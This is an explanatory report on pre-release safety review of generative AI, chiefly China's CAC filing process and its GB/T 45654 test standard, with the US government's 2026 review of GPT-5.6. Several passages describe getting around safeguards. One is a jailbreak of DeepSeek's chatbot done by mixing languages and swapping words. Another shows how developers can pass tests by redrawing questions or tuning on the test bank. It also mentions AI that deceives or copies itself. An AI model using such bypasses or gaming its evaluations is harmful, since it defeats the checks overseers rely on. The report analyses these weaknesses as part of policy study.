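# Safety review of generative AI before release: testing requirements and exemptions for trusted developers

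## What a review before release consists of

A pre-deployment review is any check of an AI model, or of a service built on one, that an outside authority requires or requests before the public can use it. The models at issue are generative, meaning they produce text, images or code in response to a prompt. China has required such a review for services offered to the public since 2023. The United States set up a voluntary review for its most capable models in 2026, and the European Union, India and several US states have each tried something else.

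Baidu, the Chinese search company, introduced its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but kept most would-be users on a waiting list, which grew to about 1.2 million according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). The bot opened to everyone on 31 August, after the government had approved products from Baidu and two other firms, as TRT World reported in *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* (2023). Today a Chinese service that passes the review gets a filing number, which its operator must display. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the system, reported a total of 1,245 filed services by the end of October 2026 in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

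OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed the public launch of its model GPT-5.6 although no US law required it to. On 26 June 2026 the company opened the model only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). After more government tests, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. According to *Scoop* (2026), by the news site Axios, a source said the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

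### What the testers look at

A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model reproduces the patterns in its training data, which is the text, code, images or recordings that the developer has gathered. A reviewer may want to see the data as well as the model, because the model can repeat anything in the data in its answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a finished model through a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Developers use it to make a model better at a speciality or to teach it to refuse certain requests. It matters to reviewers because a developer can use it to repair a model that did badly in a test, and somebody else with access to the weights can use it to undo the repair.

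Testers examine the model itself in two main ways, with benchmarks and with red-team tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, so a tester can compare two models, or one model before and after a change. OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's scores on benchmarks of command-line programming, genomics and the exploitation of software flaws. In a red-team test, people or programs attack the model without a fixed set of questions and look for whatever breaks it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it as a dedicated search for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre chip, to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests. It also worked with outside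 experts who attacked the model by hand.

Neither kind of test can prove a model safe. When OpenAI set GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, to work on the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its internal rules, but added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. A pass shows how the model performed under the test's conditions, and a user with more time or better tools may get further than the tester did.

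### From trigger to later changes

Every review needs a rule for deciding which products it covers. One option is to set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the threshold that had become common by then, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It appeals to regulators because developers know beforehand how much computing they will use, but often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. However, computing power is only a proxy for danger. The US order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), measures capability directly, through a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattack. This is closer to what worries the government, but developers cannot apply a secret threshold to their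 own models, so the order includes a procedure for asking whether a model meets it. China's review applies to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should instead cover large AI developers as such, whichever model or use is in question.

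Reviewers then need evidence, which may be documents from the developer or access to the model itself. The difference is large because documents describe only the tests that the developer chose to run. China requires both. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, lists attachments that include a self-assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also opens accounts through which officials can try the model before launch. The US order centres on access to the model, for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other early users.

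The tester may be the developer, a contractor, a government laboratory or a combination of these. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, handled the government's part of the review of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. In China, some of Bit Wise's lawyers believed that the CAC had given the work to outside agencies, but nobody could name them, and the CAC does not publish what the tests contain.

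The body that tests a model need not be the one that decides whether to release it. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", while the decision to release formally stays with the developer. In China the CAC decides, but it seldom rejects a model outright. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes through several rounds of fine-tuning. Under Belfield's proposal, future regulators who are unconvinced could also demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training rather than refuse release.

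Reviewers find the last step, keeping track of changes after release, the hardest. Developers keep changing their models after launch, and an old result may not describe the new version. Chinese rules require providers to file modifications, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found that few developers did so in 2022 and 2023. It also found that the public lists track families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different systems, share one entry. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings and one modification, though developers almost certainly altered more than one of the services already on the list in those two months. Extensions to new devices are easier to see from outside. Apple's AI features were cleared in China in July 2026 (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026), and by November Apple had registered again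 to bring them to the iPad and the Mac (AppleInsider, *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China*, 2026).

### Four kinds of regime

The lightest arrangement is notification, in which the developer tells an authority that a product exists but does not need its approval to release it. For example, China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or article, gave providers ten working days after launch to file.

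In self-assessment with disclosure, the developer or a contractor it chooses runs the tests, then reports or publishes the results. This adds evidence but no outside examiner. OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-5.6, which describes test results and safeguards, is an example. Readers rely on the developer for both the choice of tests and the results.

In voluntary government testing, a public body examines the model by agreement with the developer, who keeps the legal right to release it regardless of the results. The 2026 US framework, as written, provides for this kind of testing.

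Under an approval regime, a developer cannot lawfully or practically release a model until an authority accepts the evidence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw on the regimes for aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a company must demonstrate safety before it may sell or operate anything. They would let an AI regulator require approval before training, before publication of the weights, or before customers get access through the developer's servers.

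One kind of review can develop into another. Belfield describes a possible progression in which companies first share their own test results, then independent bodies run the tests, and finally regulators decide whether to authorise release. China went through much of this progression with little change to the wording of its rules. The 2023 measures for generative AI call for a security assessment and an algorithm filing, as the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms did, but officials began to test the models themselves before launch.

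### When the label and the practice differ

Because of that history, scholars describe the Chinese system in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, reports that lawyers see many firms now merely registering their assessments with local offices, with no need for a licence. Matt Sheehan holds that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews favour Sheehan's view. The lawyers interviewed disagreed about who starts the process and what provincial offices do, but many sources agreed that the authorities test public-facing models directly. A regulator that can hold up an application has a veto, even if the process is called registration.

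In the US, Section 3 of the June order provides that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An analysis at Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nevertheless argue that a licensing system exists in practice. Their main evidence is that two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the government forced two models by OpenAI's rival Anthropic off the market. It used export controls, which are separate from the order, so Just Security's point about the order is correct but does not settle whether licensing exists in practice. After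 seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may treat a government request as an instruction.

A developer may also have its own reasons for limiting a release. OpenAI wrote that it disliked this government access process as a long-term default, but it also attributed the phased release partly to its own uncertainty about how people might use the model. Accounts of the government's role in choosing early users differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), reported that the government had approved it. Outsiders cannot check the practice against the rules, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August and had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. How to classify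 the regime depends on what would happen to a developer that released a model over the government's objection, which the order does not specify.

### Why reviewers grant relief, and on what grounds

Review provides assurance but delays release. The World Internet Conference's experts want red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a Chinese filing usually takes two to five months, and a failed one can extend the wait to a year. Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy but concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI.

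Authorities grant relief from review requirements on five grounds. This relief can be an exemption, a shorter procedure, fewer tests or permission to reuse old evidence.

| Ground for relief | Example |
|---|---|
| Small size or low risk | A model trained with less computing than the threshold Belfield describes escapes the extra scrutiny. |
| Research or internal use | A Chinese company's in-house AI tool falls outside the filing system, as ChinaTalk notes. |
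| Use of an already reviewed model | An app that calls a filed Chinese model goes through a lighter local registration; the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 955 of these by the end of October 2026. |
| Similarity to a reviewed model | In US aviation, a manufacturer can get approval to build duplicates of an approved aircraft design, in Mark and Scher's account. |
| The developer's own record | Hypothetically, a regulator lets a company with a clean history release its next model on notice alone. |

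Similarity is easy to judge in the aviation example because the copies are meant to be identical. Two AI models may share a design and most of their training data and still behave differently, so someone has to decide how similar they must be. It can also be unclear what counts as using an already reviewed model. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* advises that an app that feeds its own documents to an unchanged filed model may still qualify for registration, but that a company that fine-tunes the weights will more likely need the full filing. AppInChina sells help with these filings, and its advice is a practitioner's interpretation, not a statement of the law.

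Relief from a requirement counts as a trusted-developer exemption only if it is granted because of the developer's own record or identity. If a different company of the same size would get the same relief when releasing the same model for the same use, the relief depends on the product or the situation, not the developer's reputation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also considers the developer, but it does so to place duties on large companies, not to lift them from reliable ones. The American phrase "trusted partner" refers to an organisation that may use a model before general release, like the 20 or so companies that had early access to GPT-5.6. Being a trusted partner does not exempt a developer from review.

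## What China tests before a chatbot may open to the public

China's review of chatbots is based on Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other national bodies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and Article 17 covers those that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. Article 17 doesn't specify any tests or a pass mark, and it doesn't require providers to wait for official approval. A national standard sets out the tests, and the CAC adds its own.

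### How a filing proceeds

The CAC runs two procedures, both called *bei'an* in Chinese. For the algorithm registration, which dates from 2022, a provider submits an online form about its service and a self-assessment. Bit Wise's sources described this as easy and largely a formality. The large-model filing came later, with the chatbots, and the same sources found it much harder because officials test the model itself. The name "large-model filing" comes from lawyers, and regulators do not use it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

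A company usually begins with the algorithm registration, which is all that many products need. Baidu registered ERNIE twice, once for the consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to other companies. If the public can use a product, the authorities also ask for the large-model filing. According to anecdotes from the industry, they sometimes ask for it even when only business customers will use the product.

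For the large-model filing, the company first tests its own training data and model, then submits the results and test accounts to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials then try the model, and the company may fine-tune it in one or more rounds. The CAC seems to stay in contact with the company after launch, much as it does with ordinary online platforms.

Angela Zhang's view that firms merely register may fit the algorithm registration, while Matt Sheehan's view that they need a licence in practice may fit the large-model filing. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argued that China's recent AI rules offer the public little protection and help the industry by spreading information and coordinating its efforts. That describes the algorithm registration but not the large-model filing, which officials now discuss in licensing terms.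 A November 2025 notice from the Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*, reports that an in-car assistant by Mercedes-Benz passed the review of several national authorities and is "approved for operation". According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a public service that skips the filing risks removal, especially if it has many users or produces illegal content. Both points strengthen Sheehan's reading for public chatbots, although the wording of Article 17 still favours Zhang's.

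### A standard with 31 risks

Developers prepare for the filing with the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard usually called GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. However, its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, and Bit Wise expected that it might become binding in practice in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft. The annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions in a filing follow its instructions. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped write it.

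The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, released in February 2024. Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. A developer must build a keyword library and a bank of test questions covering these risks, and the minimum numbers of keywords and questions reflect the drafters' priorities.

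| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | None set | 20 |
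| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | None set | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | None set | 20 |

The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 entries and the question bank at least 2,000. The minimums per risk add up to only 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so each developer decides which risks the remaining entries cover. Developers should update the keywords every week and the questions every month, which lets them keep up with the news and, as Bit Wise notes, with new censorship instructions.

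### Checks on the training data

Before collecting data from a source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or a public dataset, the developer inspects a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not collect from that source. After collection the developer samples the material again, and if it exceeds the same limit, none of the data from that source may be used for training. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers the 29 risks in the first four groups, but not the two about inaccurate or useless answers. The standard does not set a size for these samples. Whoever later assesses compliance checks at least a tenth of the developer's sampling records.

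All the data then go through a filter, which may combine keywords, classifiers (small models that sort material into categories) and human spot checks. The filtered data then undergo a final check. For each type of data, such as text or images, people review at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must be clean. A source with 4.9% bad material may enter the collection, but a dataset made up only of such sources would probably fail the final check if the filter removed nothing.

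A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the percentage of clean data, even among the billions of documents that go into a large model, because the precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the whole. If 96% of the data are clean, the estimate will typically be within about a third of a percentage point of the true figure. The method is much weaker against rare but dangerous material. If one document in 10,000 explains how to make a poison, a sample of 4,000 will contain no such document two times out of three, and finding one would barely change the percentage.

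Developers must also be able to show where the data came from. They need licences for open-source datasets, contracts and supplier guarantees for purchased data, and records of when and where they collected any data themselves. They may not collect data from a website that forbids it through the robots exclusion protocol, a file of instructions for automated visitors. For personal information, they need the person's consent or another legal basis. They also need several sources for each language and type of data, and must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard does not define "reasonably". Developers whose main concern is data can also use GB/T 45652, a companion standard on the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data.

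The standard also regulates annotation, which means labelling examples for a model to learn from. Annotators must take safety training and pass an assessment, and no one may review their own labels. Functional annotation teaches the model to do tasks, and safety annotation teaches it to avoid the 31 risks. For functional annotation, people check a sample from each batch, send the batch back for new labels if it is inaccurate, and discard it if it contains illegal content. For safety annotation, at least one reviewer must approve every item.

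It is hard to know how closely developers follow these requirements. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the authorities struggle to enforce the rules on data origin and intellectual property. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who writes as L-Squared, argued that a company could train on forbidden data and conceal it. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for looser controls on training data, with more of the restrictions placed on model outputs.

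### Questions to answer and questions to refuse

The standard's tests of the finished model use three banks of questions. The general bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from it, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks.

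A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model must refuse. It covers only the political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions for each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random draw of at least 300. A model that refused everything would pass this test, so another bank holds at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a draw of at least 300. These cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that refuses to answer whenever a user mentions Chinese politics would fail, because it has to discuss the subject in an acceptable way.

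The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any other software processes it. A company can add filters that catch many of the remaining bad answers before users see them, and the standard separately requires providers to screen what users type. This helps explain how a regime so strict about politics can accept a failure rate of one in ten.

The standard contains these minimum samples and pass marks:

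| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the source checks, before and after collection | 10% of each set of records | No use of a source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Open-source datasets | 10% of datasets | A valid licence or authorisation for all |
| Data the developer collected itself | 1,000 items, plus 100 of them or more for forbidden material | Collection records for all, and no forbidden material |
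| Purchased data | 10% of transaction records | Contract, supplier guarantees and proof of review for all |
| Users' input that goes into training | 10% of it, or 1,000 items | Authorisation for all |
| Cleanness of training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% |
| Cleanness of training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% |
| Data known to contain personal information | 1,000 items, or 10% | Consent or another legal basis for all |
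| Personal information in the training data as a whole | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for all |
| Records of annotation tasks | 10 sets | Different people for labelling and review |
| Answers to general questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Answers to general questions, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
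| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Sensitive personal information, for which a developer needs separate consent, goes through both personal-information checks again with samples of the same size. The main text of the standard includes only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers, while the sample sizes and the other percentages are in an appendix marked "for reference".

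### How much a pass proves

Suppose a model gives clean answers to 89% of all the questions a tester might draw, just short of the 90% standard. In a sample of 1,000 questions, it will give 890 clean answers on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. It needs 900 to pass, which is about one standard deviation above the average. If the answers are independent of each other, the binomial probability that the model passes is about 17%.

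The test catches most models that are clearly below the pass mark. A model with a true rate of 88% has about a 3% chance of passing. But a model with a true rate of 91%, which should pass, fails about one time in eight. The samples of 300 are less precise, so a model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse has about a 28% chance of reaching the 95% mark.

The standard requires one check by hand and another by software. If the two used independent samples and judged answers the same way, the 89% model would pass both only about 3% of the time. But the standard does not prevent a developer from drawing new questions after a bad result. With four fresh draws, the same model has a slightly better than even chance of passing a given check at least once.

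A larger weakness is that the developer writes the questions. It may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but Bit Wise's industry sources said practically no company had done so. The standard also recommends that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, and the final test may use the same bank. A model can therefore score well because the developer has already used the test questions to improve it.

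The 90% requirement also applies to all the risks combined, with no minimum for any one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a developer needs only 50 about separatism. A model that answered all 50 badly would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. The refusal test reduces this problem for the political and discrimination risks, but it doesn't cover the other 14 risks.

### What changed after February 2024

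The 2025 standard keeps almost all the percentages from TC260-003, the 2024 document, but requires somewhat larger samples of data and smaller samples of answers. TC260-003 required 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, while the 2025 standard requires 4,000 of each type. TC260-003 also had three separate checks of 1,000 answers, by hand, by keyword and by classifier, and the 2025 standard merges the keyword and classifier checks. The 2025 standard adds samples for licences, purchase contracts and consent. It also adds requirements to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to fit models that run on phones or other devices with a keyword filter and safety logs.

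The new standard also drops a 2024 rule that a developer building on another company's model had to use one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took this rule as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some lawyers told Bit Wise that a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned such a model enough. Also gone are an assessment of the chip supply chain and the rule that three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house assessment report. The new standard recommends writing annotation rules for all 31 risks, which was previously required.

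In its 2024 document, TC260 also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Removing this passage did not weaken any existing check, because no test was attached to it, but it left the document that developers follow most closely with no mention of such dangers.

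### The officials' own tests

A good result in the self-assessment does not guarantee a filing. Outsiders know about the officials' tests mostly from interviews. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* summarises what people familiar with the process told the Financial Times in 2024. By their account, the CAC had ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies submit models, which had to answer questions, many of them on politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The officials also examined training data and safety procedures. Marketing-Interactive's *Chinese censors reportedly test AI models to embody 'socialist values'* adds, from the same Financial Times report, that local CAC officials asked the questions and that the review included start-ups such as Moonshot and 01.AI.

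The Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without getting a clear reason. An employee said the tests took months of trial and error. A developer in that position cannot tell which answers to change, so it has an incentive to make the model more cautious in all its answers. The limit on refusals curbs this to some extent.

Companies also prepare to meet stricter requirements than the published ones. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, reports that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has some reason to exaggerate because it sells compliance services, but its advice is consistent with what Bit Wise heard about repeated rounds of official testing.

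Nobody outside the government knows how many applications fail, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 large models in the country, about 45% of which had completed the filing. That share is not a pass rate, because universities and research institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

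### Strong on politics, weak on dangerous capabilities

The Chinese tests cover political content more thoroughly than anything else. The keyword library and the compulsory refusals deal only with politics and discrimination, the general questions give these subjects extra weight, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to come first in the officials' tests. Chinese models appear to follow the rules more closely than foreign ones. The Decoder cites a laboratory at Fudan University that gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But ByteDance's score is far below the 90% the standard requires, which suggests that Fudan used harder questions or judged the answers more severely. A score of 90% on a developer's own questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on someone else's.

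Determined users can get around the controls. Peter Gostev, head of AI at the greeting-card company Moonpig, got DeepSeek's public chatbot to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown by mixing languages and swapping words. The standard requires providers to watch for malicious input after launch, but its question tests do not include red-teaming, so a model can pass when the questions are straightforward and still comply when a user disguises the same request.

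These tests largely leave out dangerous capabilities. The list of risks includes the promotion of terrorism and any content that the law prohibits, so a developer may well include a question about making a bomb. That would test whether the model refuses one request, but not how much it could help a skilled person over several days, or whether it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The classified US test of cyber capability is meant to measure that last ability. When the final standards came out in 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI, noted that they still concentrated on current harms and not on emerging risks from the most advanced models. In an interview cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan similarly said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming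 and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reports to the government.

Some Chinese institutions do test for such problems outside the filing system. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, assessed 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT also found that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate when testers tried to induce it. Companies sign up for these evaluations, and CAICT withholds the names in most of its results, so a user cannot easily find out which filed service runs on a high-risk model.

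In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began building a benchmark that would fill part of the gap. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will include jailbreaks, stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654, which the centre helped to draft. The benchmark therefore probably tests the same risks with tougher methods. Testing would be less likely to miss disguised requests, but there is no sign that the benchmark will measure a model's ability to help with weapons.

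China has separate rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person. According to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation, these services must undergo a security assessment when they launch, when their technology changes substantially, or when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. To address emotional dependence, the rules also require providers to alert users who show signs of addiction and to send a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break.

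Chinese policy documents now discuss the more extreme risks openly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop. TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance and released it in September. The framework goes further, warning of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee. It also has an appendix on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

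The framework is guidance, and developers don't have to pass a test under it before launch. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can apply to companies in an interview published by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The CAC already has access to models before their public launch and chooses its own questions. It could start asking about weapons or cyberattacks without amending Article 17 or the standard, and outsiders would probably first hear about the change from the companies.

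## How China has lightened its review, and for whom

China eased its rules for generative AI before they took effect. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and of everything their models produced. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, call that standard effectively impossible. Nobody can check billions of documents for truth, and a model trained on accurate text still produces false statements. The final text, published in July, requires only "sufficient measures", according to *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an article from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

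The pressure to relax the rules came from inside China. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while large companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, signed the final text directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence. MERICS ranks the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. It attributes the retreat to competition with the United States, whose chip export limits had made the future of Chinese AI companies uncertain.

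### Research and internal use

The July text also covers far fewer systems. It leaves out all research and development, and any application that the public cannot use, such as a model for medical diagnosis or running a factory. MERICS gives the example of Huawei's Pangu 3.0, a set of industrial models that can help find faults in rail freight carriages. The government wanted AI in these fields and thought its use there posed little danger to public opinion.

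This exemption is in force and may well cover more systems than any other, but nobody can count them because their owners don't have to file anything. It depends on how a company uses the model, so Baidu qualifies for an office tool, as does a start-up unknown to officials. Bit Wise suggested that companies might respond by selling to businesses instead of consumers, or by launching abroad while they wait for a filing at home.

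Hogue-Spears points out in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the exclusion also means the CAC reviews services, not models as such. Under the 2023 measures, a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally for as long as it likes without a filing. That matters little if the danger is a chatbot that gives the wrong answer about Tiananmen, but more if it is a model that can break into computer systems, because such a model could do harm without a public launch.

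### Apps that call a filed model

A company that builds a product on a filed model can often register the product with its local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead of completing the full filing. The CAC's November 2026 notice applies this route to apps and features that directly call the filed model, through an API (an interface that lets one program use another) or by other means.

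The case for this relief is that officials have already tested the model, and a developer who only calls it cannot alter its weights. But the developer can still change how the model behaves by writing the instructions it receives with each question, adding documents or giving it a personality. A homework tutor and a virtual girlfriend could run on the same filed model and carry quite different risks. Any flaw that the original tests missed will also reach every app built on that model.

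Local offices now register more products than the CAC files. In January and February 2026 they registered 46 apps while the CAC completed 48 filings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In September and October they registered 224 apps while the CAC completed 133 filings. Some of the increase may come from enforcement that led developers to register apps already on the market, so it does not prove that developers have switched from the full procedure to the lighter one.

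### What the filing totals show

The CAC's count of filed services has roughly quadrupled since the end of 2024. In the table, the figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Carnegie Endowment paper, those for February 2026 from Digital Policy Alert, and those for June from *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026). The figures for December 2025 are the February totals minus the January and February additions.

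| End of month | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Singer and Sheehan point to the rise from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that the government had grown confident in its control over what models write. The comparison exaggerates the change because the rules took effect on 15 August 2023, so the 2023 figure covers only about four and a half months. Filings rose from 14 a month in that period to 20 a month in 2024, then to about 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

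None of this shows how hard it is to get approval, because the CAC does not publish failures. The 238 approvals in 2024 would mean that almost everyone passed if 250 companies applied, but that most did not pass that year if 600 applied. A company that needed four rounds of testing also counts the same as one that needed a single round. The CAC may have made the tests easier or hired more people to run them, or there may have been more developers, or better-prepared ones.

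New kinds of product also add to the total. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that on 15 July 2026 the CAC cleared AI services made for smartphones for the first time, seven of them, from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers. The totals at least show that approvals did not slow down in 2026. The CAC completed 257 filings from July to October, compared with 192 in the previous four months.

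### Promises of an easier filing

In 2024 an unnamed Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up with the applications and was considering sorting models by risk, so that only high-risk models would go through the full filing. This is only one person's account, but it was plausible because the CAC had relaxed its security assessments for companies that send data abroad that spring, partly because it had too many applications to process.

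In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, publicly promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' compliance costs. Zhuang also spoke of improving the safety standards through "classification and grading". This is consistent with the lawyer's account, but Zhuang did not say that any class of model would be exempt from the full filing, and officials gave no details on timing.

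Since then, the 2025 standard has dropped a few of the earlier requirements, and registration has spared hundreds of apps the full procedure. But the CAC's notice of November 2026 still describes only two routes for services that can sway public opinion, filing and registration, and has no separate class for low-risk models. More than two years after the lawyer described the idea, the CAC's published procedure does not limit full review to high-risk models.

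Despite the CAC's more recent language about light regulation, even a "small" rule can add work for the companies it covers. *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (Trivium China, 2026) takes its title from the approach that the CAC's legal bureau recommended in June 2026, when it explained the new rules on AI companions. Those rules require an algorithm filing as well as the security assessment, as Guo (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* when they took effect in July.

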